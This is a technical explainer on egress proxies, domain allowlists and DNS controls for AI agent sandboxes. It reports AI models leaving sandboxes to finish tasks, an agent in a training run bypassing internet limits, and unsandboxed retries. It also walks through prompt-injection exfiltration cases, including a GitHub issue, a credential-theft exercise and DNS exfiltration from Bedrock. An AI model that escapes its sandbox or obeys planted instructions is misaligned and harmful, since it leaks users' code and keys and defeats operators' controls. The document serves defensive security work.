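# Network egress restrictions and domain allowlists for agent sandboxes

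## What network egress restrictions are and what they defend against

Network egress restrictions limit which outside computers a program may contact. Administrators have used them on servers and office machines for decades. AI agent developers now use them for much the same reason, since an agent that can run commands can also send files to a stranger.

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a whole desktop. A coding agent fixing a bug reads the source files, changes some of them, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. Developers usually confine its commands to a sandbox, a restricted environment that may be a single process with reduced permissions, a container (an isolated group of processes on a shared operating system) or a virtual machine, which simulates a separate computer. OpenAI's *Inside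 the Codex sandbox*, which describes the sandbox for the company's coding agent, gives the example of commands that organise photographs. They can read and change files in the pictures folder but have no network access, so they cannot upload anything.

Egress is network traffic that leaves the sandbox. A domain allowlist is a list of the only hostnames, such as pypi.org, that a sandbox may contact. An egress proxy is a program outside the agent's control that receives outbound requests and forwards or refuses each one. It runs outside the sandbox because an agent with a shell might switch off or rewrite a filter running inside. The allowlist governs downloads as well as uploads, because a download also begins with an outbound request. GitLab, a code-hosting company, warns that an agent free to call any domain can leak source code and tokens and download a malicious package.

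### What an observer sees when an agent installs a package

A filter can act only on the information it can read, and most of an ordinary web request is encrypted. Suppose an agent installs a Python package from pypi.org, the language's public package registry.

The installer first looks up the IP address of pypi.org through the Domain Name System (DNS), because computers on the internet find each other by these numerical addresses. As *DNS Privacy Considerations* (Wicinski, 2021) explains, the client sends its query to a recursive resolver, typically run by an internet provider, employer or public service. Unless the resolver has the answer cached, it queries the root servers, then the servers for ".org", then the servers responsible for pypi.org. Anyone on the path between client and resolver can read the name if the lookup is unencrypted, as almost all lookups were when Wicinski wrote,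 though encrypted forms were spreading. The observer learns which site the installer is about to contact, but not which package it will request.

A sandbox that blocks web traffic but leaves DNS lookups unrestricted can still leak data, because a lookup is itself a small outbound message that can reach a server controlled by the domain's owner. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends limiting lookups to designated, trusted resolvers. This presumably helps only if the resolver also refuses names the sandbox doesn't need, since it could otherwise pass the query on to the domain owner's server.

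Next the installer opens a connection to the IP address on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. An observer can see both the address and the port. The address doesn't reliably identify the site, because one server often hosts many domains and a domain's address can change. For this reason, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for running agents on server clusters, treats rules based on IP addresses as insufficient and requires rules based on domain names.

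The client and server then set up encryption with a protocol called TLS. The client's opening message ordinarily includes the hostname in plain text, in a field called Server Name Indication, so that a server hosting many sites can select the right one. In *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, Rescorla, Oku and colleagues call this field perhaps the most sensitive information that the current version of TLS leaves unencrypted. Their extension, a proposed standard since March 2026, encrypts it. An observer can then see which hosting provider the client is contacting but cannot tell from the handshake which of that provider's sites it is requesting. This improves privacy for people browsing the web, but it also means that a filter relying on the plain-text name can no longer identify the site.

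The installer now sends its HTTP request. The request contains a method (GET to fetch something, POST to submit something), a path that identifies the package, headers that may include a key or password, and sometimes a body of data. The whole request is encrypted, so the observer can measure how many bytes go each way and when, but cannot read the request to see whether it fetches a package or sends out a source file.

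With an egress proxy, the client does not need to look up the hostname itself. It sends the proxy a CONNECT request, which indicates only the hostname and port of the target, according to a draft from the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols. If the proxy accepts, it opens the connection and relays encrypted bytes in both directions without reading them. MDN's *CONNECT request method*, a reference page for web developers, warns operators to restrict such tunnels to known ports or a configurable list of safe targets. In its simplest form, then, a domain allowlist checks one hostname that the client supplied. To check anything further, such as the method or the path, the proxy has to decrypt the connection, which is known as TLS termination.

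Installing a Python package normally requires access to two domains. The installer consults the index at pypi.org and then downloads the files from a host under pythonhosted.org, so an allowlist with only pypi.org would let it find a package but not download it.

### An issue report with a hidden instruction

OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a documentation page for the cloud version of Codex, gives an example of the danger. A user asks the agent to fix an issue (a bug report) on the code-hosting site GitHub. The issue contains a malicious instruction disguised as a step for reproducing the bug. The agent follows it and sends the last commit message, which describes the most recent change to the code, to the attacker's server.

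A similar attack could expose a company's private code and credentials. Suppose a developer gives a coding agent a private repository, and the working folder contains an API key, a secret string that lets software use a paid or private service. The developer asks the agent to fix an issue filed by a stranger, who has hidden in it an instruction to send the code and the key to an address the stranger controls. The stranger doesn't need to break into anything, because the developer's request is reasonable and the agent has permission to read every file it touches.

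Security researchers call planting such instructions prompt injection, a term coined by the programmer Simon Willison. They call sending data to someone who should not have it exfiltration. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that language models are vulnerable because the developer's request and the stranger's issue end up in one sequence of tokens, and the model has no reliable way to rank instructions by where they came from. He distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into saying something its maker has forbidden. A developer who confuses the two may assume prompt injection only leads to answers that embarrass the vendor, and overlook the risk of having their own keys stolen.

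Willison's "trifecta" is a set of three conditions that together make theft possible:

- the agent has access to private data;
- the agent takes in untrusted content, meaning anything an attacker could have written;
- the agent can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data off.

The coding agent meets all three conditions because it has access to the repository and key, reads the issue, and has an open network connection. A single tool can also meet all three. Willison cites a GitHub connector, a tool server that gives an agent access to an outside service. It could read public issues written by anyone, read private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) in a way that exposed the private material.

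The theft fails if any one condition is missing. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) bases a design rule on this: until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of the three properties in a session. Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a malicious message. The designer can let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from the real inbox, or let it send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The first two remedies would make a coding agent less useful, because it often has to work on issues from strangers and cannot fix a bug in code it may not read. Egress restrictions target the third condition, the ability to send data out, which a coding agent can more often do without. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* calls network policy the most direct way to remove that condition.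 In one experiment, *Silent Egress* (2026), the model still followed planted instructions in two-thirds of runs under a stricter system prompt, while a domain allowlist blocked every attempt to send data out.

Meta defines its third property more broadly than Willison does, as the ability to "change state or communicate externally". An egress restriction limits external communication, but an agent with no network access can still change state on the machine where it runs.

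### Why the cause of a request does not matter

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks of agents by origin into user misuse, model misbehaviour and outside attackers. In user misuse, a person directs the agent to do something harmful, through malice or carelessness, such as running a destructive command they do not understand. In model misbehaviour, the agent takes a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen its Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task, and adds that more capable models make fewer plain errors but are better at finding routes nobody thought to forbid. Outside attackers use prompt injection as well as conventional attacks on the software around the agent.

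A network limit applies to all of these because the proxy decides by destination. It blocks a connection to an unlisted server whether a careless employee, a confused model or a stranger's issue report prompted it. Defences that work on the model, such as training it to be suspicious or having a second model screen its actions, depend on something looking wrong, which is not always the case. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into starting the coding agent Claude Code with a prompt that read like routine task instructions. One step was to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The company was testing its own product with a single repeated prompt, so the figure doesn't show how often such tricks work in general. The reason for the failure applies more widely: the instruction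 came from the user, and model-level defences take the user's wishes as their reference point. Anthropic concluded that only controls on the environment could have helped, namely egress controls that block the transmission and file limits that keep the credentials out of reach.

Egress restrictions don't constrain a user who can lift them, and on a personal machine, the person who might misuse the agent is often the one who approves its domains. NVIDIA therefore suggests company-wide denylists that local users cannot override. The restrictions also fail if an attacker compromises the proxy that enforces them.

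### Why file limits and network limits need each other

The phishing exercise showed the need for limits on both network and file access, and neither works well alone. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced sandboxing in Claude Code, explains why. Without network isolation, a compromised agent can send out sensitive files such as SSH keys, which are used to log in to other machines. Without file isolation, it can escape the sandbox and gain network access.

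A less obvious risk is that an agent can escape the sandbox by writing files. Many programs read settings or run scripts from fixed places on the disk whenever they start. If an agent can write to those places, it can plant code that the user's software will later run with the user's permissions, outside the sandbox and without going through the proxy. NVIDIA's list of mandatory controls therefore includes egress control and two rules about files. The agent must not write outside the workspace (the folder in which it does its job), and it must not write to agent configuration files even inside the workspace.

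File limits are not enough on their own either, because the valuable material is often already in the workspace. NVIDIA notes that project folders commonly contain files of access tokens, and the API key in the running example is among files the agent must be able to read. Compilers and build tools also need libraries and settings stored elsewhere on the machine, and OpenAI observes that confining reads to the workspace would break many ordinary workflows. When an agent has broad read access, it may also be able to read secrets elsewhere on the disk, and the network limit becomes the main protection against leaking them.

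### No network, an allowlist, or an open network

An operator can choose from three basic policies. With no network, the sandbox can't contact anything outside, so both the stranger's instruction and the package installation fail. "No network" usually refers to the commands the agent runs. The language model commonly runs on a vendor's servers, so something still has to carry text to and from it. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the agent process may reach DNS, an internal gateway and a short list of outside hosts, typically just the model's address, while the sandbox that executes code typically has no outside access.

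An allowlist lets the agent reach package hosts but blocks connections to unknown servers. How much protection this gives depends on what the permitted hosts accept, since a site that serves packages or code may also accept uploads. Some operators add a category between allowed and blocked for domains on neither list. OpenAI says the network policy for its own use of Codex allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

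With an open network, the agent can contact any host, and only the model's own judgement or a person watching can stop it from contacting one that a hidden instruction names. An open network can still be defensible if the agent has nothing worth stealing. Meta's example is a research assistant that browses arbitrary sites with no logged-in accounts and little private information beyond the user's question.

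The policy can also change during a job. Many tasks need the network mainly at the start, to fetch dependencies, so an operator can split the job into a setup phase, when scripts prepare the environment, and an agent phase, when the model is in control. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) gives a short code example that allows two hosts, installs the packages, then refuses all web requests. In the running example, the agent would read the stranger's issue only after web requests were blocked. If fixing the bug turned out to require a new library, someone would have to restore access first.

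### What egress restrictions leave untouched

Blocking network access does not protect the files in the workspace. An agent that follows a planted instruction can still delete the repository, corrupt its data or introduce a subtle flaw. OpenAI describes a case where the effects continue after the session ends. The agent alters a locally installed copy of a code-formatting tool, in a folder that version control often ignores, so the change may not appear when the developer reviews the work. The developer's editor later runs that tool outside the sandbox whenever a file is saved, with whatever network access the editor has.

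Egress restrictions also do little against attacks that stay inside an application. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) studies language models built into web applications and finds that the value of network rules depends on the type of attack. When an attack requires the model to reach an internal server or an attacker's machine, a deny-by-default rule can stop it even after the model has been compromised. Network rules play a smaller role against attacks that tamper with a database query or plant a script in a web page, and the main protection has to come from the application and the prompts.

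Connectors are another gap. A connector that runs outside the sandbox makes its own requests to its service, and the sandbox's allowlist does not by itself restrict those requests. According to Anthropic, the design of its desktop agent Claude Cowork confines a compromised model to the user's chosen folder only until the user adds connectors.

The agent's finished work also leaves the sandbox by a route that no proxy inspects. If the stranger's issue leads the agent to write a vulnerability into its fix, the developer may approve the change and release it to customers. This is why OpenAI tells users to review Codex's output and work log as well as limit its domains.

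## Forcing an agent's traffic through one checkpoint

An egress proxy can refuse only the requests that reach it. An agent's commands can bypass the proxy's allowlist if they can also connect directly, hand the job to a helper program outside the sandbox, or hide data in a DNS lookup, so the operator has to remove every other route. Most of the documented failures involve a route that somebody left open for convenience or did not count as network access.

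### Why a proxy setting is only a request

The usual way to point a program at a proxy is to set an environment variable, a named value that a program inherits when it starts. By convention, HTTP_PROXY and HTTPS_PROXY hold the proxy's address. Many tools read them, including, according to Anthropic, the downloader curl, the JavaScript installer npm and the version-control program git (when it works over HTTPS). But the operating system doesn't force programs to read these variables. Plain ssh and most database drivers ignore them, malicious code can ignore them on purpose, and an agent with a shell can change them.

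On a machine with no other controls, a package installer that follows the proxy environment variables will use the proxy, but an untrusted script can ignore them and connect directly. To enforce the policy, the operating system or the network has to block every route that doesn't lead to the proxy. Tools still need the variables to find the proxy, but a program that ignores them will then fail to connect.

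As of October 2026, database drivers and plain ssh can't connect from Claude Code's sandbox, even to an allowed host. Neither can anything that doesn't use TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. This rules out the network test ping and the newer web protocol HTTP/3. The error helps identify the cause. If a tool uses the proxy but its host isn't allowed, the user gets a prompt or the tool gets a refusal from the proxy. If a tool ignores the proxy, it reports an unreachable network or a failed name lookup, and adding the host to the allowlist won't help.

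### Claude Code's sandbox runtime, step by step

Anthropic released the runtime behind this sandbox as open source in October 2025, and other companies have adopted it. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes how the company wraps the same runtime around the jobs of its Duo agents. Suppose Claude Code uses it to install a Python package:

1. Claude Code runs a proxy on the user's machine, outside the sandbox.
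2. It starts the installer inside a boundary that the operating system enforces. On Linux, a tool called bubblewrap places the installer in a separate network namespace, a private set of network interfaces and routes. This namespace has no connection to the real network. On macOS, Claude Code uses Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox framework, with rules that by default block every connection except the one to the proxy's local port.
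3. On Linux the installer now needs some way to reach the proxy. Anthropic provides one through a Unix domain socket, an endpoint that programs on the same machine use to exchange data without the network. A small relay program called socat passes the traffic along.
4. Claude Code sets the proxy variables, so the installer knows where to send its requests.
5. The installer asks the proxy for pypi.org, and the proxy compares the name with its lists of allowed and denied domains. If the name is on neither list, the installer waits for a decision. Depending on the settings, the user decides, a second model decides or the proxy refuses outright.
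6. If the answer is yes, the proxy looks up the address, connects and relays the encrypted bytes.

The boundary also covers every process the installer starts. If a package runs an install script that launches another program, that program has no more network access than the installer.

OpenAI's Codex uses much the same design on Linux, judging by a change to its code titled *feat(linux-sandbox): implement proxy-only egress via TCP-UDS-TCP bridge*. One relay on the host connects the proxy's local port to a Unix socket. A second relay inside the namespace connects that socket to another local port, so a sandboxed program can reach the proxy through an ordinary port on its own machine. If Codex finds no usable proxy, it fails closed and blocks the traffic.

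A network namespace cuts off network connections, but it doesn't by itself stop a command from communicating with other programs on the machine through Unix sockets in the file system. Anthropic gives the example of the socket that controls Docker, a program for running containers, where access amounts to access to the whole host. The runtime can block Unix sockets with seccomp, a Linux feature that restricts which requests a program may make of the operating system. As of October 2026, this filter is optional in Claude Code. It matters most under WSL2, the Linux environment inside Windows. WSL2 launches Windows programs over a Unix socket, so without the filter a sandboxed command can start a Windows program outside the Linux sandbox. In the Codex change, the equivalent filter blocks Unix sockets whenever the command's traffic goes through the proxy.

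Local network ports raise a similar problem. On Linux, a sandboxed command gets its own "localhost", the name a machine uses for itself, so it can't directly reach a database or test server running outside the sandbox. On macOS, a developer who needs such a server can turn on a setting that lets commands connect to any local port. This also exposes every other service on those ports. Anthropic warns that a service without a password, such as a debugger, could then act on the command's behalf outside the sandbox.

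Replacing the proxy can also open a gap. Claude Code has two port settings that let an organisation use its own proxy, for instance to log or inspect traffic. Claude Code's domain lists, prompts and address checks don't apply to traffic through that proxy. If only one port is set, the built-in proxy still serves the other and a command can use either, so a command can avoid the built-in proxy's rules if the organisation's proxy is less strict.

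### Virtual machines and clusters

With a virtual machine, the filter works even if the program isn't set up to use a proxy. The guest system's network card is simulated, so the host handles everything the guest sends. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* describes a firewall on the host, outside a lightweight virtual machine, where code in the sandbox can't change or disable it. When a program opens what looks like a direct outbound TCP connection, the host redirects it to the firewall. A database driver that ignores the proxy variables would fail in Claude Code's sandbox, but this kind of firewall can still intercept its traffic and apply a rule to it.

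Docker's agent sandboxes are also virtual machines. Docker blocks outbound TCP to unlisted destinations by default, and it blocks direct communication between sandboxes under any policy. Without the second restriction, a sandbox with no internet access might pass its files to one that has it. An allow rule for a Git server's hostname or address is enough for git to work over SSH, but no rule can allow ping.

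Companies that run many agents often use Kubernetes, a system that distributes containers over a cluster of machines. Its standard network policies recognise only IP addresses. With hostname-aware policies, the cluster's networking software watches DNS replies and permits the addresses that belong to an allowed name. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* compares support for them on the three large cloud providers in late 2026:

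- Microsoft's service offers them as a paid add-on, and Microsoft notes that performance may suffer above roughly 1,000 requests per second per pod (a pod is the smallest unit Kubernetes runs, usually one container).
- Google's service offers them natively but tracks at most 50 addresses for each name.
- Amazon's built-in policies don't understand hostnames, so an operator has to install the networking software Cilium or force all traffic through an egress proxy.

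The comparison draws on the providers' documentation, and the paper's single author measured neither security nor speed.

### A setup phase with internet, an agent phase without

The cloud version of Codex splits each job into a setup phase and an agent phase. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex first creates a container and copies the repository into it. It then runs a setup script with internet access. After that, it applies the environment's internet setting, which is off by default, and starts the agent.

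The split also keeps some credentials away from the model. A setup script may need a password for a company's private package registry. If the user stores it as a "secret", Codex makes it available to setup scripts only and removes it before the agent phase. Ordinary environment variables last for the whole task, so the agent can read an API key stored in one.

Similarly, each cloud session of Anthropic's Claude Code runs in an environment for which the user can allow or deny network access. The environment can also have a setup script, which runs before Claude starts.

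The weak point is that the setup phase also runs other people's code. The model isn't in control yet, so hidden instructions can't influence it, but many package managers let packages run their own scripts during installation. A malicious package in Codex's setup phase has the source code, the secrets and full internet access all at once. It can send out the code and secrets before the agent phase begins, so restrictions on the agent wouldn't stop it.

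It can also leave something behind for the agent phase, such as an altered tool that the agent will later run, text for the model to read, or a copy of a secret. The text could contain a prompt injection, and OpenAI itself names a dependency's README file as one place where an injection could appear. Codex removes secrets from the environment, but presumably can't detect that a script has written one to a file. With the network off, none of these can contact an attacker directly, though they can still corrupt the code that the agent returns. If the user has given the agent internet access, they may be able to do both.

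Caching prolongs the damage from a bad package installation. Codex keeps a container's state for up to 12 hours so that later tasks start faster, and on business and enterprise plans, everyone with access to an environment shares the cache. The bad package could therefore end up in a colleague's task hours later. Resetting the cache clears the saved container, but the next setup would reinstall the package unless someone also fixed the dependency list.

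A setup phase doesn't need an open network, however. Vercel describes a workflow that starts with access to a package registry, loses some of that access before untrusted code runs, briefly gains one destination for its output, and ends with no outbound access, all without a restart. A malicious package could still run, but it could send data to far fewer places.

### What runs outside the checkpoint

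Connectors can run outside an agent product's sandbox, and built-in web tools and helper scripts often do too. A user who sees "sandbox on" could easily assume that they all run inside it.

GitHub states in its documentation, as of 2026, that the Copilot cloud agent's firewall applies only to processes the agent starts through its Bash tool, which runs shell commands. The firewall doesn't apply to connectors or to the setup steps a repository defines. When it blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command responsible, which can help a reviewer spot an attack. If a connector sent the same request, it would bypass the firewall and no warning would appear.

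Claude Code's list is longer. In October 2026, the following run outside its sandbox:

- connectors on the user's own machine, which run with the user's full access;
- hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at fixed points in its work;
- smaller helpers, such as the command that fills the status line;
- the built-in tools for reading and editing files, fetching web pages and searching the web, which follow separate permission rules;
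- computer use, in which Claude controls the user's real desktop.

The web tool, WebFetch, is the most likely to surprise an administrator. If a company limits the sandbox to three domains, the installer and every other shell command can reach only those three, but the limit doesn't apply to WebFetch. Even the strict setting that refuses all unlisted hosts without asking doesn't affect it. However, a rule that permanently allows WebFetch to visit a domain also opens that domain to sandboxed commands. An administrator who wants one policy for both has to write the permission rules as well as the sandbox list.

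Codex's web search tool also works even when commands have no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of May 2026. By default, the tool returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This makes it harder for an attacker to get a newly planted instruction to the model, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

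Hooks also give a sandboxed command an obvious place to plant code that will later run outside the sandbox. The sandbox therefore blocks writes to the files that define hooks, even inside the project folder, and users can't exempt individual files. They can lift the protection only by turning off file isolation entirely. Claude Code allows this for people who only want to restrict network connections, but Anthropic warns that a command could then use these files to widen its own access on the next run.

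Widening the boundary closes most of these gaps. Anthropic suggests running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime, so that connectors and hooks fall inside it. The allowlist then has to include the agent's connection to its model. In a cluster, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives each connector its own pod with its own restrictions. If a connector turned malicious after an update, the agent could still call it, but the connector could not contact an arbitrary outside host.

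### Commands that leave the sandbox by permission

Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and on macOS several common command-line programs fail there when they check a site's encryption certificate. Users can list such tools as exceptions, and Claude Code then runs them outside the sandbox, with no file limits and no proxy. If an exception covers a script in the project folder, Claude can rewrite the script and then run it with the user's full access, so Anthropic recommends narrow patterns for exceptions.

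Claude Code also has a more general way out, which Anthropic calls an escape hatch. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code includes the name of any blocked host in the result. Claude examines the failure and may run the command again with the sandbox disabled. In October 2026, who approves this depends on the permission mode:

| Permission mode | What happens to the unsandboxed retry |
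|---|---|
| Manual, or automatic acceptance of file edits | The user gets a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed |
| Auto | A second model evaluates the command |
| "Don't ask" | Claude Code refuses the retry |
| Bypass permissions | The retry runs without a prompt |

The prompt is the main safeguard in the manual mode, and a user can lose it by accident. People write allow rules to avoid approving the same command repeatedly, but a rule that matches a command inside the sandbox also approves its retry outside, without a prompt. Someone who allows a download tool, assuming the proxy will limit its destinations, also allows it to contact any host on a retry. Anthropic offers a rule that restores the prompt for every retry and takes precedence over the allow rule.

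The firmer fix is to set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false, labeled strict sandbox mode in the settings panel. Claude Code then ignores requests to run commands without the sandbox, although tools on the exceptions list still run outside it. Where the user sets this option has mattered less since version 2.1.285. Before then, a repository's own settings file could override the user's choice and turn the retry back on, which was a risk when the repository came from a stranger.

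Bypass mode also lets commands that stay in the sandbox reach hosts outside the allowlist, unless the user or an administrator has turned on one of the settings that lock the list. Without such a lock, the checkpoint lets through almost all traffic from an unattended agent in this mode, even with the sandbox on.

### Name lookup as a route of its own

DNS lookups can carry data out of a sandbox, but operators easily overlook this because a lookup seems only to prepare for a connection. Many systems allow lookups even when they block every connection that might follow.

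Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter runs code for AI agents, and one of its network settings is called Sandbox Mode. On 16 March 2026, researchers at Phantom Labs reported that this mode still resolved domain names while it restricted other outbound connections. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* describes how they hid instructions in a data file. The instructions influenced the code an agent wrote to process the file, and that code used domain name lookups to receive commands from outside and send data back. The researchers listed the account's storage and extracted whole files, including credentials and personal data, while the environment still reported that network access was disabled.

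Amazon reviewed the work and concluded that the mode was behaving as intended. It issued no patch, but changed its documentation to say that Sandbox Mode provides limited external network access and allows DNS resolution. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo advised customers to move critical workloads to the service's VPC mode, which uses a private network. Amazon's reply is a defensible description of the design, but a customer who chose a setting called "Sandbox Mode" could reasonably have expected more isolation.

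The data left through DNS lookups, but the interpreter's cloud permissions determined what the researchers could read. The default role in Amazon's starter kit can include read access to every storage bucket in the account and full access to the account's stored secrets, far more than most data analysis requires. The perimeter had an opening for DNS, and a sandbox that also controlled lookups would have closed the channel the researchers used. The case does not support the broader conclusion of Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security firm Acalvio, that perimeter controls are inherently insufficient for agents that execute code.

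DNS filtering can fail in other ways too. In September 2026, the Press Trust of India reported that an agent in an OpenAI training run had got past the filtering and contacted an outside chatbot (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*).

A sandbox can guard against data leaks through DNS lookups by letting only the proxy resolve hostnames, and only after checking them against the allowlist. Claude Code's sandbox does this. A sandboxed command cannot reach a DNS server directly, so its own lookups fail and it has to pass the hostname to the proxy. If a planted instruction tells the agent to encode an API key in a made-up hostname under an attacker's domain, the proxy rejects the name without looking it up. Data could still leak through hostnames covered by an allowed wildcard (a rule that covers every subdomain of a site), but only to the name servers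 of a domain the operator has chosen to trust.

Hostname-aware policies in a cluster can also leave DNS open. The sample policy in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* limits an agent's connections to a gateway and one model host, but lets the agent look up any name. An operator who copied it would block ordinary uploads but leave open a path like the one in the Bedrock case. Replacing the wildcard in the DNS rule with the names the agent needs would narrow that path.

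Moving DNS lookups to the proxy creates a new problem, because the owner of an allowed domain controls which address the lookup returns. The owner could point the domain to an address inside the user's network, such as a cloud machine's metadata service, which can hand out credentials. The proxy would then connect to that internal service on the agent's behalf. This attack is called DNS rebinding when the address changes between the check and the connection.

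Claude Code's proxy refuses a hostname that resolves only to local addresses, a check Anthropic added in version 2.1.284. It still connects to an allowed name on a private company network, because developers often need to reach one. The check doesn't apply when a corporate proxy further along does the lookup. As of May 2026, Codex is stricter by default. It blocks names that resolve to private addresses even if they match the allowlist, and any name whose lookup fails or times out. OpenAI calls its check best-effort. To prevent DNS rebinding completely, the proxy would have to connect to the same address it had checked. OpenAI recommends additional controls lower in the network for anyone who expects hostile DNS.

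### When the sandbox cannot start

A sandbox depends on operating system features that may be missing. If the sandbox can't start, the agent can either refuse to run commands (failing closed) or run them without the sandbox (failing open). Two widely used agents fail open by default.

As of October 2026, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if a required program is missing or the platform doesn't support it. The sandbox doesn't support native Windows, so commands there always run unprotected. Setting `failIfUnavailable` to true makes Claude Code exit at startup instead. A company that relies on the sandbox needs both this setting and the one that disables the retry, because they cover different failures. Administrators can enforce both for every developer through centrally managed settings.

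GitLab's Duo agents behave similarly, according to its documentation from late 2026. If the job's container image (the packaged system that the job runs in) lacks the sandbox runtime, or the job doesn't have the privileges to create a sandbox, the job runs without one. GitLab puts a warning in the job's log, which may go unread until something has gone wrong. The network rules that the project and its administrators wrote then no longer apply, and the job can contact anything its host machine can reach. GitLab justifies the fallback as a way to keep jobs running.

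Administrators can select "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which makes the job fail with an error in that case. Individual projects can't turn this setting off, but they may be able to bypass it. The setting only checks that the runtime's command exists in the job, and a project that supplies its own container image or setup script controls what that command is. GitLab acknowledges that it can't guarantee isolation for such projects. For jobs that may run unprotected, it recommends a firewall on the host or a cluster network policy, neither of which depends on anything inside the job.

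A sandbox can also start normally but fail to enforce its restrictions. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* records a bug of this kind in the runtime that both products use. If the policy listed no allowed domains, the runtime didn't properly enforce the network restriction. An empty list is the strictest policy possible, so the bug affected operators who wanted to block all network access. Anthropic fixed it in version 0.0.16, and GitLab requires at least 0.0.20 in custom images. Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for @anthropic-ai/sandbox-runtime in npm* lists the severity as low, which seems too low for a bug that could let traffic out of a network sandbox.

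Codex's configuration on a user's own machine could mislead in the same way. As of May 2026, one switch gives commands network access and another turns on the proxy that filters their traffic. Both are off by default, which is safe. If a user turns on network access but not the proxy, commands get unrestricted access, even if the configuration file lists permitted domains.

Failing closed can also block legitimate work. In June 2026, a change to GitLab's default configuration stopped Duo jobs from starting in new and uncustomised projects. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) attributes this to the sandbox's egress proxy, which didn't support WebSocket, a protocol for long-lived connections. In the forum thread *Hosted Shell container cannot clone from github.com*, users of OpenAI's hosted shell report that downloads failed even from allowlisted hosts when the proxy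 was unreachable. In both cases the checkpoint had become a single point of failure. An operator under pressure to restore service may be tempted to switch it off. If individual projects can't change the setting, someone with authority has to make that decision deliberately.

A status message can be wrong, as it was in the Bedrock case, so the operator should test the boundary from inside the sandbox. Anthropic recommends asking Claude to run a few harmless commands that should fail, and declining if it offers to retry them outside the sandbox. Typing the same commands at Claude Code's shell prompt isn't a valid test, because commands typed there usually run outside the sandbox.

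## How a proxy decides whether a destination is allowed

Once every connection has to pass through the proxy, the proxy's rules determine what the sandbox can reach. Products differ in the details, but a careful proxy handles a new connection roughly like this:

1. Extract the hostname and port from the request.
2. Normalise the name, for instance by converting capitals to lower case and dropping a final dot, since neither changes which site it refers to. Refuse anything that isn't a valid hostname.
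3. Test the deny rules. If one matches, refuse.
4. Test the allow rules. If none matches, refuse or ask for a decision.
5. Look up the name's IP address.
6. Refuse if the address belongs to the machine itself, a cloud metadata service or a private network that the operator hasn't opened.
7. Connect to the address that passed the check.

The lookup comes after both lists because a lookup can itself carry data out, as it did in the Bedrock case.

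Suppose a company lets its agent install Python packages and use the company's own sites, apart from the payroll system. Its allow rules are `pypi.org`, `*.pythonhosted.org` and `*.example.com`, and its only deny rule is `payroll.example.com`. The proxy would handle four requests as follows:

| Requested hostname | Matching rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `PyPI.org` | Allow `pypi.org`, once the name is in lower case | Passes to the address check |
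| `files.pythonhosted.org` | Allow `*.pythonhosted.org` | Passes to the address check |
| `payroll.example.com` | Allow `*.example.com`, deny `payroll.example.com` | Refused, because the deny rule wins |
| `collector.example.net` | None | Refused, or held for a decision |

If the stranger's issue report names the server `collector.example.net` and the proxy refuses the connection, that server receives nothing, not even a DNS query.

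### Wildcards, deny rules and empty lists

The same wildcard can cover different hosts in different products. *Codex CLI Network Proxy*, an independent blog post (Vaughan, 2026), describes three patterns in Codex. `example.com` matches only that name. `*.example.com` matches direct subdomains such as `api.example.com`, but not `example.com` itself. `**.example.com` matches the domain and all its subdomains at any depth. An example in Docker's documentation from March 2026 uses `*.pypi.org` to permit Python packages. By Vaughan's account, the same rule in Codex wouldn't cover `pypi.org` itself, which hosts the package index. Anyone who copies a list from one product to another should test it.

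Some products reject wildcards that are too broad. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox software for agents, accepts a wildcard only in the first part of a name, according to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*. It won't load a policy that contains `*.com` or a bare `*`. Claude Code accepts a bare `*` in the WebFetch rules that also open domains to sandboxed commands. A rule with a wildcard elsewhere, such as `example.*`, works for WebFetch but has no effect on sandboxed commands. Even a narrow wildcard allows every subdomain under it, no matter who created it, which is a particular risk with shared cloud domains.

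Deny rules usually override allow rules. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* recommends using a deny rule to block one host that a broader wildcard would allow, as in the payroll example. Docker's *Policies* gives an organisation's rules precedence over a developer's own. But a deny rule can block too much. Vaughan's sample company policy for Codex allows two domains and denies `*`, which Vaughan presents as a way to refuse everything else. In a product where deny rules always win, the policy would also block the two allowed domains.

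An empty allow list can have opposite effects in different systems. In Claude Code, it permits no host without a further decision. According to Blaxel's *Proxy domains*, the documentation for a hosted sandbox service, an empty list permits every domain that no rule forbids. Anthropic's sandbox runtime once behaved similarly because of the empty-list bug described earlier. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* dates the fix to 26 November 2025. The public vulnerability record listed the runtime library but not Claude Code. Security researcher Aonan Guan complained that affected teams therefore had no notice that their sandbox had been open.

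A Claude Code rule with no port allows connections to every port on the host, whereas OpenShell requires the operator to specify a port.

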